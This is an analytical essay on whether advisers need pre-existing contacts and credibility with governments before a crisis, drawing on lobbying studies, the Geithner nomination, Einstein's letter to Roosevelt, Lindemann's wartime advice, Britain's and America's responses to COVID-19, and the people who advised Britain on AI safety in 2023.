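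Expertise had some value too. Politicians mostly had ties with lobbyists from their own party, but among the lobbyists tied to a given politician, the experts were more likely than the others to belong to the opposing party. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians want information and will cross party lines to get it. Connections and expertise both raised a lobbyist's revenue, but the premium for connections was more consistent. In a 2011 draft, they had made the stronger claim that the connections premium was "considerably larger".

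Their result on sudden demand is the most useful for the argument about preparation. When an issue became a legislative priority, specialists in it did not earn more, and lobbyists who had worked on other subjects took on the additional work. By contrast, lobbyists associated with a party earned more when that party was in power. A health lobbyist can apparently learn enough about banking to be useful when Congress turns to it, but a Republican lobbyist can't become a trusted Democrat when the Democrats win.

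This supports the view that contacts are harder to acquire quickly than knowledge. It also shows that people who start late on a subject can still get work on it, perhaps because they bring contacts from elsewhere. An institute that has studied a neglected problem for ten years should therefore expect others to start working on it when it becomes popular, and some of these newcomers will know more ministers than the institute's staff do.

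Whether connections matter more than expertise depends on how scarce each is. Many people in Washington understand tax deductions, but few can get a meeting with the chairman of the Finance Committee the same afternoon. On a new technical subject, only twenty people in the country might have the expertise, and officials might seek them out. The lobbying data don't rule this out, since almost all of the data concern subjects on which Congress has legislated for decades.

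### Donors and meetings

Campaign donations, like personal ties, can help people get meetings with policymakers. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) report what they describe as the first randomised field experiment on whether politicians treat donors better. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It randomly chose which offices to tell that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available between three and four times as often when their office was told.

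Chance determined what each office knew, so the donors' expertise or confidence can't explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman also stress that legislators and their staff did not already know the donors. But the number of senior meetings was small. According to a news report on an early version of the study, quoted by the Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available to people they took for ordinary constituents. Even if all 191 offices had been in that group, that would be fewer than five offices, so the exact multiple deserves little weight.

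The experiment also doesn't show why donors did better. Offices may have hoped for money, but Kalla and Broockman told an interviewer quoted by ThinkProgress that offices may also have expected donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. If so, being a donor is a rough signal that a stranger is worth meeting. A professorship or a well-known employer might serve the same purpose for an adviser who knows nobody.

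Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no evidence that municipalities in five American states favoured political donors when responding to freedom-of-information requests. The two results are compatible because the law requires a city to answer a records request whoever sends it, while a member of Congress has little time and can refuse any meeting.

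The congressional experiment weakens the claim that access requires an old relationship, because the offices responded to a single fact about people they had never met. Research institutes would have trouble copying the method, since American charities can't legally donate to campaigns, though their staff and funders can. A donation that gets someone a meeting also doesn't make the office believe that the visitor is honest or competent.

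### The Geithner nomination

These studies all concern ordinary politics. The best evidence from a crisis comes from the autumn of 2008, after the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers turned trouble in the mortgage market into a general financial panic. At about three o'clock on Friday 21 November, news leaked that President-elect Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Geithner had never worked in the private sector, but his job had brought him into regular contact with the heads of some financial firms and not others.

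Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The value of connections in turbulent times*, asked whether investors valued firms' connections to Geithner. For 603 banks and financial firms, they counted executives' meetings with him in his official diary from January 2007 onwards. They repeated the analysis with two other measures of connection, shared board memberships and a New York headquarters.

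Share prices were swinging wildly that week, so a simple comparison would have been worthless. The economists estimated how each firm's shares normally moved with the market and measured how far they departed from that pattern. They also compared each connected firm with a combination of unconnected ones whose shares had behaved similarly in the past. The government rescued Citigroup, the firm with the most ties to Geithner, on the Sunday between the leak and the official announcement, so the economists dropped the 10% of firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. This removed most of the largest banks.

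By the end of Monday, the first full trading day, the connected firms had gained 6.0% relative to comparison firms, and after ten trading days they had gained 12.4%. Firms whose executives had met Geithner more than twice gained more on that first day than those with one or two meetings. The price of insurance against default also fell for connected firms, which suggests investors thought them less likely to go bankrupt.

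In January 2009 the Senate Finance Committee disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay more than $34,000 in tax, and for about a week it was unclear whether the Senate would confirm him. Over four trading days, the connected firms did worse than the others by 7.9 percentage points. This drop is harder to dismiss as coincidence than the November gain, because any other explanation for the gain would also have to account for why the same firms did worse on news of Geithner's unpaid tax.

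Acemoglu and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere and mostly failed to find it. The connected firms made no unusual gains when the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, or when the insurer AIG got its bailout that September. Ties to Geithner's rivals for the job did not raise share prices in November. Firms linked to four other Treasury secretaries, Paul O'Neill, John Snow, Henry Paulson and Jack Lew, did not gain when news of their nominations came out. Raymond Fisman and others had earlier estimated the value of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney at zero.

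They explain the difference with the "connections in a crisis" hypothesis. In October 2008 Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund, and the Treasury decided which firms received capital by criteria few outsiders understood. A secretary with that much discretion and little time will naturally call people he knows and appoint people he trusts. In calmer periods he has more rules to follow and more time to consult strangers, so knowing him is worth less.

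This is close to the evidence needed to support the asset argument, and it is the only measurement here that compares a crisis with normal times. But only 12 connected firms remained in the main test after the exclusions. Leaving out one of them, the investment company Blackstone, or giving less weight to extreme cases weakens some of the first-day results.

A firm that first met Geithner in the summer of 2008 had done little to prepare in advance, so Acemoglu and colleagues reran the test using only his meetings in 2007, before the bailouts began. The first-day gain held up, at about 5%, but only six firms were connected. The ten-day gain did not hold up in their standard regressions. Ties made before the crisis seem to have been worth something, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the main result.

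The contrast between crisis and calm is weaker still, because only one of the appointments was made in a crisis. Geithner also differed from the others in ways unrelated to timing. O'Neill had run an aluminium company and Snow a railway, and a Treasury secretary can do much less for either than for a bank. Paulson is a better comparison, since he came from Goldman Sachs, but he had only one identifiable connected firm. Its shares fell 2.0% on the day of his nomination, when the market fell 1.6%.

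Assuming the effect is real, the firms benefited without having planned for an emergency. They knew Geithner because they had business with the New York Fed. An outside adviser who wants a similar tie might do better to help officials with their routine work than to cultivate them in case of a disaster.

### Why revenue and share prices don't measure influence

A client who pays a lobbyist expects something in return, but the payment doesn't show that the client got it. Suppose two companies want opposite versions of a clause, and each pays a well-connected lobbyist $200,000. If the lobbyists cancel each other out, they earn $400,000 between them and Congress passes the clause it would have passed anyway. Either company might still have been right to pay, because it could have lost if only its rival had hired a lobbyist.

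Clients also hire lobbyists for reasons other than changing the law. Some want early warning of what Congress will do, and others want to show their board that they are represented in Washington. A lobbyist may spend most of her time supplying research and drafts to politicians who already agree with her, which may help them get more done without changing anyone's mind.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients benefit. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, cites research finding that former members of Congress deliver results for their clients more often than other lobbyists do. This is closer to evidence of influence, but the clients who can hire former members may be the ones with a strong case and plenty of money. Bombardini and Trebbi's review of this research, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, lists the effect of lobbying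 on government policy among the main unresolved problems of method.

Share prices have a different weakness, because they reflect what investors expected on a particular day, and investors in November 2008 were frightened and often wrong. Even if they correctly predicted that a connected firm would gain, its share price wouldn't show why. The firm might gain because Geithner took its chief executive's advice, hired its staff, or understood its finances well enough to see that it was worth saving. Only the first would be influence by an adviser in the sense used here.

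A private gain also does not mean that the government decided well. If a connected bank received help that should have gone to a sounder bank whose directors had no connections, the connected bank's shareholders would be richer but the public would be worse off.

The payments do support a more limited conclusion, that access helps. Clients who watch their spending pay extra for it year after year and stop when a particular senator leaves, and they are unlikely all to be mistaken. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* describes access as having little value to interest groups in itself, but as a step toward decisions that matter much more.

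### Researchers and officials

Most people who hope to advise governments on catastrophic risk are closer to academics than to lobbyists, and the evidence about academics is weaker. The standard summary is a 2014 systematic review by Kathryn Oliver and colleagues of what helps and hinders policymakers in using research. It covered 145 studies, mainly in health policy. The most often reported aids were collaboration between researchers and policymakers, and better relationships and skills. The most often reported obstacles were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late.

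Counting how often studies mention a factor does not measure how much difference it makes. An official may use a researcher's work because they are friends, or may have befriended the researcher because the work was useful. Interviewees also tend to say that contact is valuable, particularly if they spend much of their time on it.

If officials fail to use research because they can't find it or because it comes after the decision, a clear paper published in time might help more than years spent building relationships. That fits Friedman's advice to keep ideas available at least as well as it fits Dafoe's advice to keep trusted people available. But a relationship may be how a researcher learns that a decision is due next month and that officials would welcome a four-page paper.

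### How quickly contacts disappear

In *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* (2020), the political scientist James Strickland studied former American state legislators who became lobbyists. He found that their connections and knowledge "expire" as new members replace their old colleagues, and that interest groups hire fewer former legislators as a result.

In a later study, Strickland estimated the size of the loss. Few states publish what lobbyists earn, so he used old directories to count their clients in five periods between about 1949 and 2009. Former legislators usually had more clients than other lobbyists, but this advantage was 0.04 to 0.09 clients smaller for each additional percentage point of turnover, the share of a legislature's seats that new members filled every two years.

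That effect is small per point, but turnover in some states fell by 40 points or more over the period. On the higher estimate, a 40-point fall would give the average former legislator 3.6 more clients than otherwise. The link was strongest in legislatures with many permanent staff. Strickland suggests that former staff members, who have contacts of their own, may become an attractive substitute once a former legislator's friends have left. He compared each state with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between states, but something else that changed along with turnover could still account for part of the result.

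A simple equation shows what this kind of loss does to someone building a network:

A(t+1) = (1 − d)A(t) + u

Suppose an adviser starts with no useful contacts, makes 12 new ones a year and loses a third of her existing ones each year. She has 12 after one year, 20 after two and about 25 after three. The total levels off at 36, where she loses as many contacts each year as she makes. She reaches 70% of that level in three years and 87% in five. In general, the total levels off at the number of contacts she makes each year divided by the share she loses.

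Suppose a colleague spends twenty years building up to the same 36 contacts and then stops. Three years later he has about 11, while a newcomer who began on the day he stopped has 25. Under these assumptions, recent effort counts for far more than a long history, and someone who wants to be ready for a crisis at an unknown date has to keep working on their contacts indefinitely.

The conclusion depends on how fast contacts disappear. In the next table, new contacts stay at 12 a year and only the rate of loss changes.

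| Share of contacts lost each year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 33 | 78 | 120 |
| One-third | 25 | 35 | 36 |
| One-half | 21 | 24 | 24 |

If an adviser loses a tenth of her contacts each year, starting early helps a lot, because after ten years she has more than twice as many as after three. If she loses half each year, the extra seven years add only three contacts.

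Senior ministers are among the quickest to leave their posts. If everyone has the same chance of leaving each year, the average time in a post is one divided by that chance, so losing a third a year means an average of three years. Seven people, not counting acting secretaries, ran the US Treasury between January 2001 and January 2025, averaging about three and a half years each. Britain had seven chancellors of the exchequer between May 2010 and July 2024, averaging about two years each, and one of them, Kwasi Kwarteng, lasted less than six weeks.

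Legislators stay longer. In the study of former congressional aides, only about a fifth had a former boss leave Congress over eleven years. Legislators' junior staff may leave sooner. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues point out that an aide with a tie to a powerful senator has good reason to leave for a lobbying firm while the senator is still in office. An outside adviser can therefore lose her contact in an office even if the legislator stays.

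The equation underestimates how long connections last because it counts a contact who changes jobs as lost. Some officials move to another department, and a few get promoted. The bankers who knew Geithner at the New York Fed kept their connection to him when he left, and it became more valuable. This is a reason to get to know capable people early in their careers, when they have time to talk, although nobody can predict which of them will run the Treasury.

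The equation is too optimistic in another respect, because it spreads the losses evenly over time. Governments lose people in bunches, as Britain did in 2024 and the United States did in 2025. If an election removes two-thirds of the adviser's 36 contacts, she has 12 left. At her usual pace she will have 20 after a year and 25 after two. If a crisis came in the new government's first months, she would have a third of her normal network, however many years she had spent building it. She could reduce that risk by getting to know opposition politicians and permanent civil servants, though they may be of little use to her until the government changes.

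## Whom did governments trust in earlier emergencies?

The studies of lobbyists and bankers measure what a connection earns. Records of past emergencies bear more directly on the argument for building credibility and relationships before a crisis, because they sometimes show who warned a government, how the warning arrived and what happened next. In 1939, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb reached President Franklin Roosevelt through someone else's acquaintance, so their case tests whether advisers need contacts of their own. The wartime quarrel between two British scientists tests whether a trusted adviser gives good advice. In early 2020, Britain and the United States both had experts who had prepared for a pandemic alongside officials, so their experience tests whether such preparation is enough.

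### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In March 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and a colleague at Columbia University in New York showed that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split. This meant that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, was possible. Szilard was a refugee with a three-month guest arrangement at Columbia and no contacts in Washington.

The physicists first relied on their scientific standing alone. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, says that Columbia's George Pegram telephoned the Navy that March and arranged for Enrico Fermi to brief it. Fermi had a Nobel Prize, but the Navy only asked him to keep it informed. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser, afterwards telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. Szilard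 asked Gunn for research money in July and was politely refused.

Szilard found a better route almost by accident. He wanted to stop Belgium from selling Congolese uranium to Germany, and thought of Albert Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian queen. He consulted Gustav Stolper, a refugee economist who had sat in the German parliament. Stolper telephoned Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told Szilard to bypass the government departments and offered to take a letter from Einstein to Roosevelt in person. Szilard drafted a long and a short version because he didn't know how much the president would read, and Einstein signed the long one.

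Szilard had the knowledge, Einstein had the reputation, and Sachs knew Roosevelt. They combined these assets in little more than a month, between Szilard's first visit to Einstein in July and 15 August, when Sachs had the letter. The FDR Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011) notes that Einstein already knew the Roosevelts personally, which makes the example less clear-cut. Even so, the physicists used Sachs to deliver the letter, and Sachs thought the choice essential. He later said of Roosevelt, "No scientist could sell it to him" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Einstein-Szilard Letter*, 2017).

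Sachs then took eight weeks to see the president. The FDR Library attributes the delay to the outbreak of war in Europe. The UW Information School adds that Sachs was known as a talker and that Roosevelt's staff kept him away to save the president's time. By late September Szilard was writing to Einstein that Sachs might "be of no use to us", and HistoryNet reports that Szilard and his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner decided to give Sachs ten more days. They had also contacted the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who never replied. People who reach policymakers through an intermediary depend on that person's standing, which is hard to judge from outside.

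Sachs finally met Roosevelt on 11 October. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the president was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. In his response to Einstein on 19 October, Roosevelt (1939) wrote that he had convened a board to investigate uranium.

The board met two days later. Szilard recalled that the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, lectured the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case somebody might look again at the Army's budget, and Adamson promptly let them have $2,000 for graphite. The total promised was $6,000, but the Army and Navy didn't transfer it until February 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring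 of 1940.

The introduction also did little to make officials trust the physicists. In spring 1940 the board's chairman, Lyman Briggs, told Sachs he thought Szilard and Fermi should not attend its next meeting, because the subject was secret. Sachs objected, and they attended. In June, Briggs opened the first meeting of a new technical group by announcing that he would dissolve it when the meeting ended. Several members were foreigners or recent citizens, and he feared a congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on their recommendation and the reaction failed. Even if he fully believed their physics, he could not defend relying on them, and the simple models leave out this part of credibility.

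Spending on uranium research grew slowly. Smyth puts the contracts approved by November 1941 at about $300,000, when a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. He cites reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, encouraging reports from Britain and pressure from a number of physicists as the reasons for the decision to expand in December 1941. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research and had direct access to Roosevelt, took the question to him that autumn.

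The letter probably brought some early work forward by months, but it is hard to credit it with the decision of 1941. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives it more weight, calling it vital and saying that it led to the Manhattan Project, the full-scale effort to build the bomb. The letter did produce the first official committee, and the $6,000 bought graphite for measurements that strengthened the case in May 1940. However, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, though most physicists thought it too distant to worry about. British scientists also reached their own conclusions.

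### Lindemann and Tizard

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, became Winston Churchill's friend in the 1920s and remained close to him through the 1930s, when Churchill was out of office. During those years Lindemann's rival, Henry Tizard, had the better official position, as chairman of the air defence committee that backed radar from 1935. Lindemann sat on the committee, and when he lost arguments there, he took them to Churchill. In a letter in Churchill's papers (*Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*), Tizard complains that Churchill had attacked the committee in writing, based on Lindemann's criticisms, without first asking for Tizard's views.

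When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann gained influence in government and Tizard lost it, as The Spectator (1961) recounts. Neither man's scientific ability had changed, but Churchill's appointment had made Lindemann's old tie to him more valuable, as Geithner's appointment did for the banks connected to him. In 1935, when Churchill was not a minister, anyone advising a young scientist on whom to befriend would probably have suggested the ministers of the day.

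Lindemann ran Churchill's Statistical Section, a small staff that analysed the war in numbers. Its work reached Churchill as personal minutes from Lindemann, often with a draft for Churchill to sign (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024). Churchill had twice failed the mathematics-heavy entrance examination for officer training. He had "only the shakiest grasp of science" (*Churchill and the scientists*, The Past), so he could judge Lindemann much more easily than the calculations.

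On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a paper on bombing Germany. The novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow made it notorious in lectures at Harvard in 1960. According to Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, Cherwell argued that bombers concentrating on working-class housing could soon destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns. Tizard calculated that this estimate was five times too high, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist advising the Navy, calculated that it was six times too high. If those factors apply directly to the share of houses destroyed, the share would be a tenth by Tizard's figure and about a twelfth by Blackett's.

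The policy depended on that difference. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), Snow told his audience that everyone knew the bombing was not worth doing if the critics were right. But Lindemann had power and his critics did not, so the government went ahead. Snow ended by citing a postwar survey that had supposedly found Lindemann's estimate ten times too high.

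Later evidence undermines several parts of this story. In a letter to the Earl of Birkenhead (1961), Solly Zuckerman, a scientist who had studied the effects of bombing during the war, traced the tenfold "finding" to a lecture by Blackett, who was a party to the dispute. Zuckerman also reported that the American survey's volume on housing contained nothing about an overestimate by Lindemann. The fivefold and sixfold objections do date from 1942.

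The timing also weakens Snow's account. According to Canada's official history of its wartime air force, 234 aircraft attacked the old port of Lübeck on the night of 28 March 1942. Bomber Command chose Lübeck partly because its narrow streets and timbered houses would burn well, and the port had been on a list of targets since February. Lindemann wrote his paper two days after the raid, so he could not have persuaded Churchill to begin a policy that Bomber Command was already carrying out.

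Others supported Lindemann's arithmetic. In an Air Ministry minute to Norman Bottomley on 2 April 1942, Baker compared Lindemann's estimate of the bombs needed for decisive damage with one by the air commander Arthur Tedder. He found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. In a minute to Churchill on 6 April, the air secretary, Sinclair, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", but warned that bomber production would first have to meet certain conditions. In a minute to Lindemann on 20 April, Tizard doubted that the policy could be decisive before the middle of 1943, a more limited objection than the one Snow made famous.

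Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, goes further and argues that Lindemann's influence has been exaggerated, noting that Lindemann himself brought several of his critics to Churchill's attention. This weakens the claim that he kept rivals away from Churchill, though an adviser can recommend good scientists and still win every argument with them.

The main effect of Lindemann's friendship with Churchill was probably that his paper gave the prime minister a scientific reason to continue a policy the Air Ministry already wanted. Snow claimed he had more influence than that. Even so, the case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that trust will lead governments to good advice. If Tizard or Blackett was right, Churchill received an estimate that was wrong by several hundred per cent from a friend he trusted, and expert objections did not stop the policy. Nothing suggests that Lindemann was dishonest.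 Churchill may have learned a good deal about his loyalty from twenty years of friendship, but little that would help him judge an estimate of how many houses a ton of bombs would destroy.

Snow conceded some of his critics' points about the two men but held to his conclusion about institutions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, he maintained that Britain must never again tolerate a "scientific overlord", even if he were "the wisest scientist in the world". A minister who cannot check the calculations himself needs at least two advisers who can, and must be willing to hear them disagree.

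### SAGE and SPI-M

By 2020 Britain had a system that seemed to meet Snow's demand. A standing group of epidemic modellers, SPI-M, had advised the health department on pandemic influenza for years. Some of its members had worked with government for much longer. Neil Ferguson, Matt Keeling and Mark Woolhouse had all modelled the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in farm animals. SPI-M's work went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which ministers rely on in a crisis. SAGE draws its members from many universities and agencies, and was co-chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty.

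These experts did not need an intermediary like Sachs. SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, two months before Boris Johnson announced a national lockdown on 23 March. Access was still unequal. In a 2021 article on what "guided by the science" meant in practice, Cairney distinguishes between core insiders such as Vallance and Whitty, specialists on the advisory groups, and outsiders who had to make their case in public.

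Ministers received alarming figures early. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told MPs in 2021 that by 31 January 2020 the government had adopted a worst-case planning figure of 820,000 deaths. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the government had done "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. It cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The number depends on the model's assumptions, but when an epidemic doubles every few days, even a week's delay can lead to many more deaths.

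Some of the delay came from politicians who heard a warning and did not act on it, but the advice also contributed. On 16 March, SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days, according to its minutes. A week later it estimated three to four days. Over a fortnight, an epidemic grows sevenfold if it doubles every five days and sixteenfold if it doubles every three and a half. Ministers who trusted the first figure would have thought they had more time than they did. Hancock told the MPs that he bitterly regretted not overruling the early scientific advice on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus.

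Two Commons committees that investigated the response in 2021 blamed groupthink among officials and their scientific advisers, who had settled on the same view and were too slow to learn from other countries. The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, made a similar criticism of the preparations, finding that advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent and that the country had prepared for influenza. Long acquaintance may have contributed to both faults. People who have planned together for one disease share the assumptions behind that plan, and a member who wants to be invited back has a reason not to disagree. But the inquiries did not show that a panel of strangers would have done better, and some of the outsiders were badly wrong.

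A personal tie also seems to have mattered inside Downing Street. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, testified that Ben Warner, a data scientist he knew from the Brexit referendum campaign, helped convince him in mid-March that the existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals. Cummings had brought Warner into government and had his own conduct to defend, so his testimony calls for some caution. If his account is right, officials with long-standing institutional credibility needed help from a non-epidemiologist whose main advantage was that Cummings already trusted him.

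### The Red Dawn emails

The American group had experience and connections, but no formal role in the decision. Its members exchanged warnings on an email chain called "Red Dawn", started by Duane Caneva, the chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security. The New York Times published many of the messages in April 2020. Two of the chain's most active members, Carter Mecher and Richard Hatchett, had worked in George W. Bush's White House on a plan to slow a pandemic before a vaccine was available by closing schools and keeping people apart.

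On 28 January Mecher wrote, "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad." President Donald Trump did not ask Americans to avoid gatherings and stay at home where they could until 16 March, almost seven weeks later.

The group did reach serving officials. Robert Kadlec, who ran emergency preparedness at the health department, was on the chain, and on 23 February he reacted with alarm to a message about people spreading the virus without symptoms. According to the New York Times, senior health officials then agreed to recommend that Trump move towards closures and social distancing. On 25 February, before they could meet him, another official, Nancy Messonnier, warned the public that everyday life might be severely disrupted. Share prices fell and Trump was furious. The meeting never took place, and on 26 February he put his vice president in charge of the response.

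The experts had persuaded someone who could persuade others, but their influence did not reach the president. One explanation is that Mecher and Hatchett's standing in the White House had faded, because they had built it under earlier presidents and most of the people who had known them there had left. Another is that Trump did not want to hear the message from anyone. The emails are not enough to tell which is right. The difference matters to someone deciding where to invest, because better contacts might solve the first problem but would not help with the second.

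The episode also bears on Friedman's disagreement with Dafoe over whether to prepare plans or planners. A written plan for early closures had existed since 2007, and American states and cities used many of its measures when they finally acted in March. The idea had therefore survived thirteen years and several changes of government better than its advocates' access to policymakers had. But the plan depended on acting early, and its existence did not get anyone to use it in time.

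### What remembered cases leave out

Advisers do not strictly need their own ties to policymakers. Szilard needed only to find somebody who had one, and he did so in weeks. But Sachs's acquaintance with Roosevelt and Einstein's fame had taken years to acquire, so the physicists could skip building these assets only because other people had already built them. Someone preparing for a crisis might do as well to know many possible intermediaries as to court a few ministers. The case for this is weaker if the adviser expects to be needed for months, because an introduction did not stop Briggs from dissolving the group.

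Ties to government were not sufficient in 2020. SAGE had regular access to government and Red Dawn had a sympathetic official, but Britain and the United States still acted late. The quality of advice also varied independently of how much governments trusted it. Einstein's 1939 letter, the most admired warning here, was wrong about the danger that prompted it, since Germany never came close to building a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known. The letter was not foolish, though, because nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb.

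A larger difficulty is that if only the successful advisers are remembered, contacts can seem to matter more than they did. Suppose that 100 people warn a government of various disasters, 80 with good contacts and 20 with none, and that it listens to 16 of the first group and four of the second. Four-fifths of the successful advisers had contacts, so a historian who studied only them might conclude that contacts were decisive. But the government listened to one in five of each group, and the connected advisers predominate only because more of them came forward.

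Historians can also make the opposite mistake and miss the effect of contacts. If 20 of the 100 had contacts, and the government listened to ten of them and ten of the other 80, only half of the people it heard would have had contacts. Contacts would look useless, although they had raised the chance of a hearing from one in eight to one in two. Historians cannot tell these situations apart without knowing about the people who were not heard, and those people rarely leave records.

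Advisers are also more likely to be remembered if they were right. The Red Dawn emails became famous because Mecher's prediction came true. If the virus had faded away in February 2020, the New York Times would have had little reason to print them, and nobody would now cite a group of experienced officials who raised a false alarm as a lesson. A fair test would start with warnings collected before anyone knew which would come true, and record whom each author knew in government at the time.

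## Who advised the British government on AI in 2023, and how were they known to it?

The British government became suddenly interested in AI in 2023, and there is unusually good evidence of whom it consulted. It published progress reports as it worked, a parliamentary committee questioned the people responsible within a week of the main event, and both advisers and critics wrote accounts at the time. Most of the documents come from people who gained access to the government, but several show when an adviser and the government first met, and so whether they had a relationship before ministers needed it.

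### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

Britain already had an AI policy, which *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) traces from the 2017 industrial strategy to the March 2023 white paper. The white paper relied on existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner, to deal with AI in their own fields using their existing powers. Ministers had paid much less attention to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and what it might soon be able to do.

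On 13 April the Financial Times published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of a widely read annual report on the field. He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems nobody knew how to control, and that governments should step in. Later that month the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. Hogarth was not yet involved in the taskforce.

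On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to a TIME magazine account on Magzter, they talked politely about economic opportunities until Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing the dangers of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration did not become public until 30 May, so either Sunak knew of it early or the magazine's two unnamed sources combined separate conversations. *Rishi Sunak Mentions "Existential Threats" in Talk With OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (Panickssery, 2023), a forum post, quotes what appears to be the official summary, which suggests that the risks did come up.

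In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, and the three companies agreed to give the taskforce access to their models. Policymakers at that point were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

Hogarth became the taskforce's chair on 18 June. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised to model the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and to give its chair enough authority to make decisions quickly.

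On 7 September the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce named the first seven members of its advisory board. Three were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The other four were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor; Matt Clifford, a technology investor; and two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The taskforce also announced its first partner organisations, and by 30 October it had 11.

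The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before releasing them. Sunak had already announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute.

The next table lists each main adviser's part in these events and how the government most likely came to know them. Advisers with no publicly documented earlier tie to the government may still have had one.

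| Adviser | Part in 2023 | Route in |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce | Investing and public writing; no earlier government post documented |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the summit; vice-chair of the advisory board | Earlier work with government, as chair of a public research agency |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board; chair of an international scientific report | Scientific standing |
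| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Scientific standing; former team leader at OpenAI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | The department's only frontier AI researcher in June | The secretary of state recruited him; no earlier tie documented |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Memos and seconded staff | Published research; shared projects with other advisers |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Advice, comments on a government paper, a part-time secondee | Earlier work aimed at government, from 2021 |
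| ARC Evals | Partner for testing models | Earlier tests for OpenAI and Anthropic; Christiano co-founded its parent body |
| Center for AI Safety | Partner for contact with scientists | Research and public campaigning; no earlier British tie documented |
| RAND | Research partner | Long record of research for governments |
| Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Met Sunak; promised access to models | Company position; in Hassabis's case also earlier contact with government |

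### Old ties and new ones

Clifford best fits the argument that credibility and relationships with policymakers are assets built before a crisis. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he already chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research, when Sunak chose him to prepare a summit in a few months. On 8 November, he told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier and would leave that Friday, because he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". The other summit representative, Jonathan Black, was a civil servant on leave at Oxford, so he too already knew how Whitehall worked.

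Hassabis also had a history with the government. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reports that Dominic Cummings brought him into a meeting of SAGE, the government's emergency science committee, during the pandemic. The New Statesman (2026) reports that he briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. But Altman and Amodei were also at the May meeting, most likely because they ran companies whose cooperation Sunak wanted. Hassabis's earlier ties may have got him a more private hearing, but he didn't need them to get a meeting.

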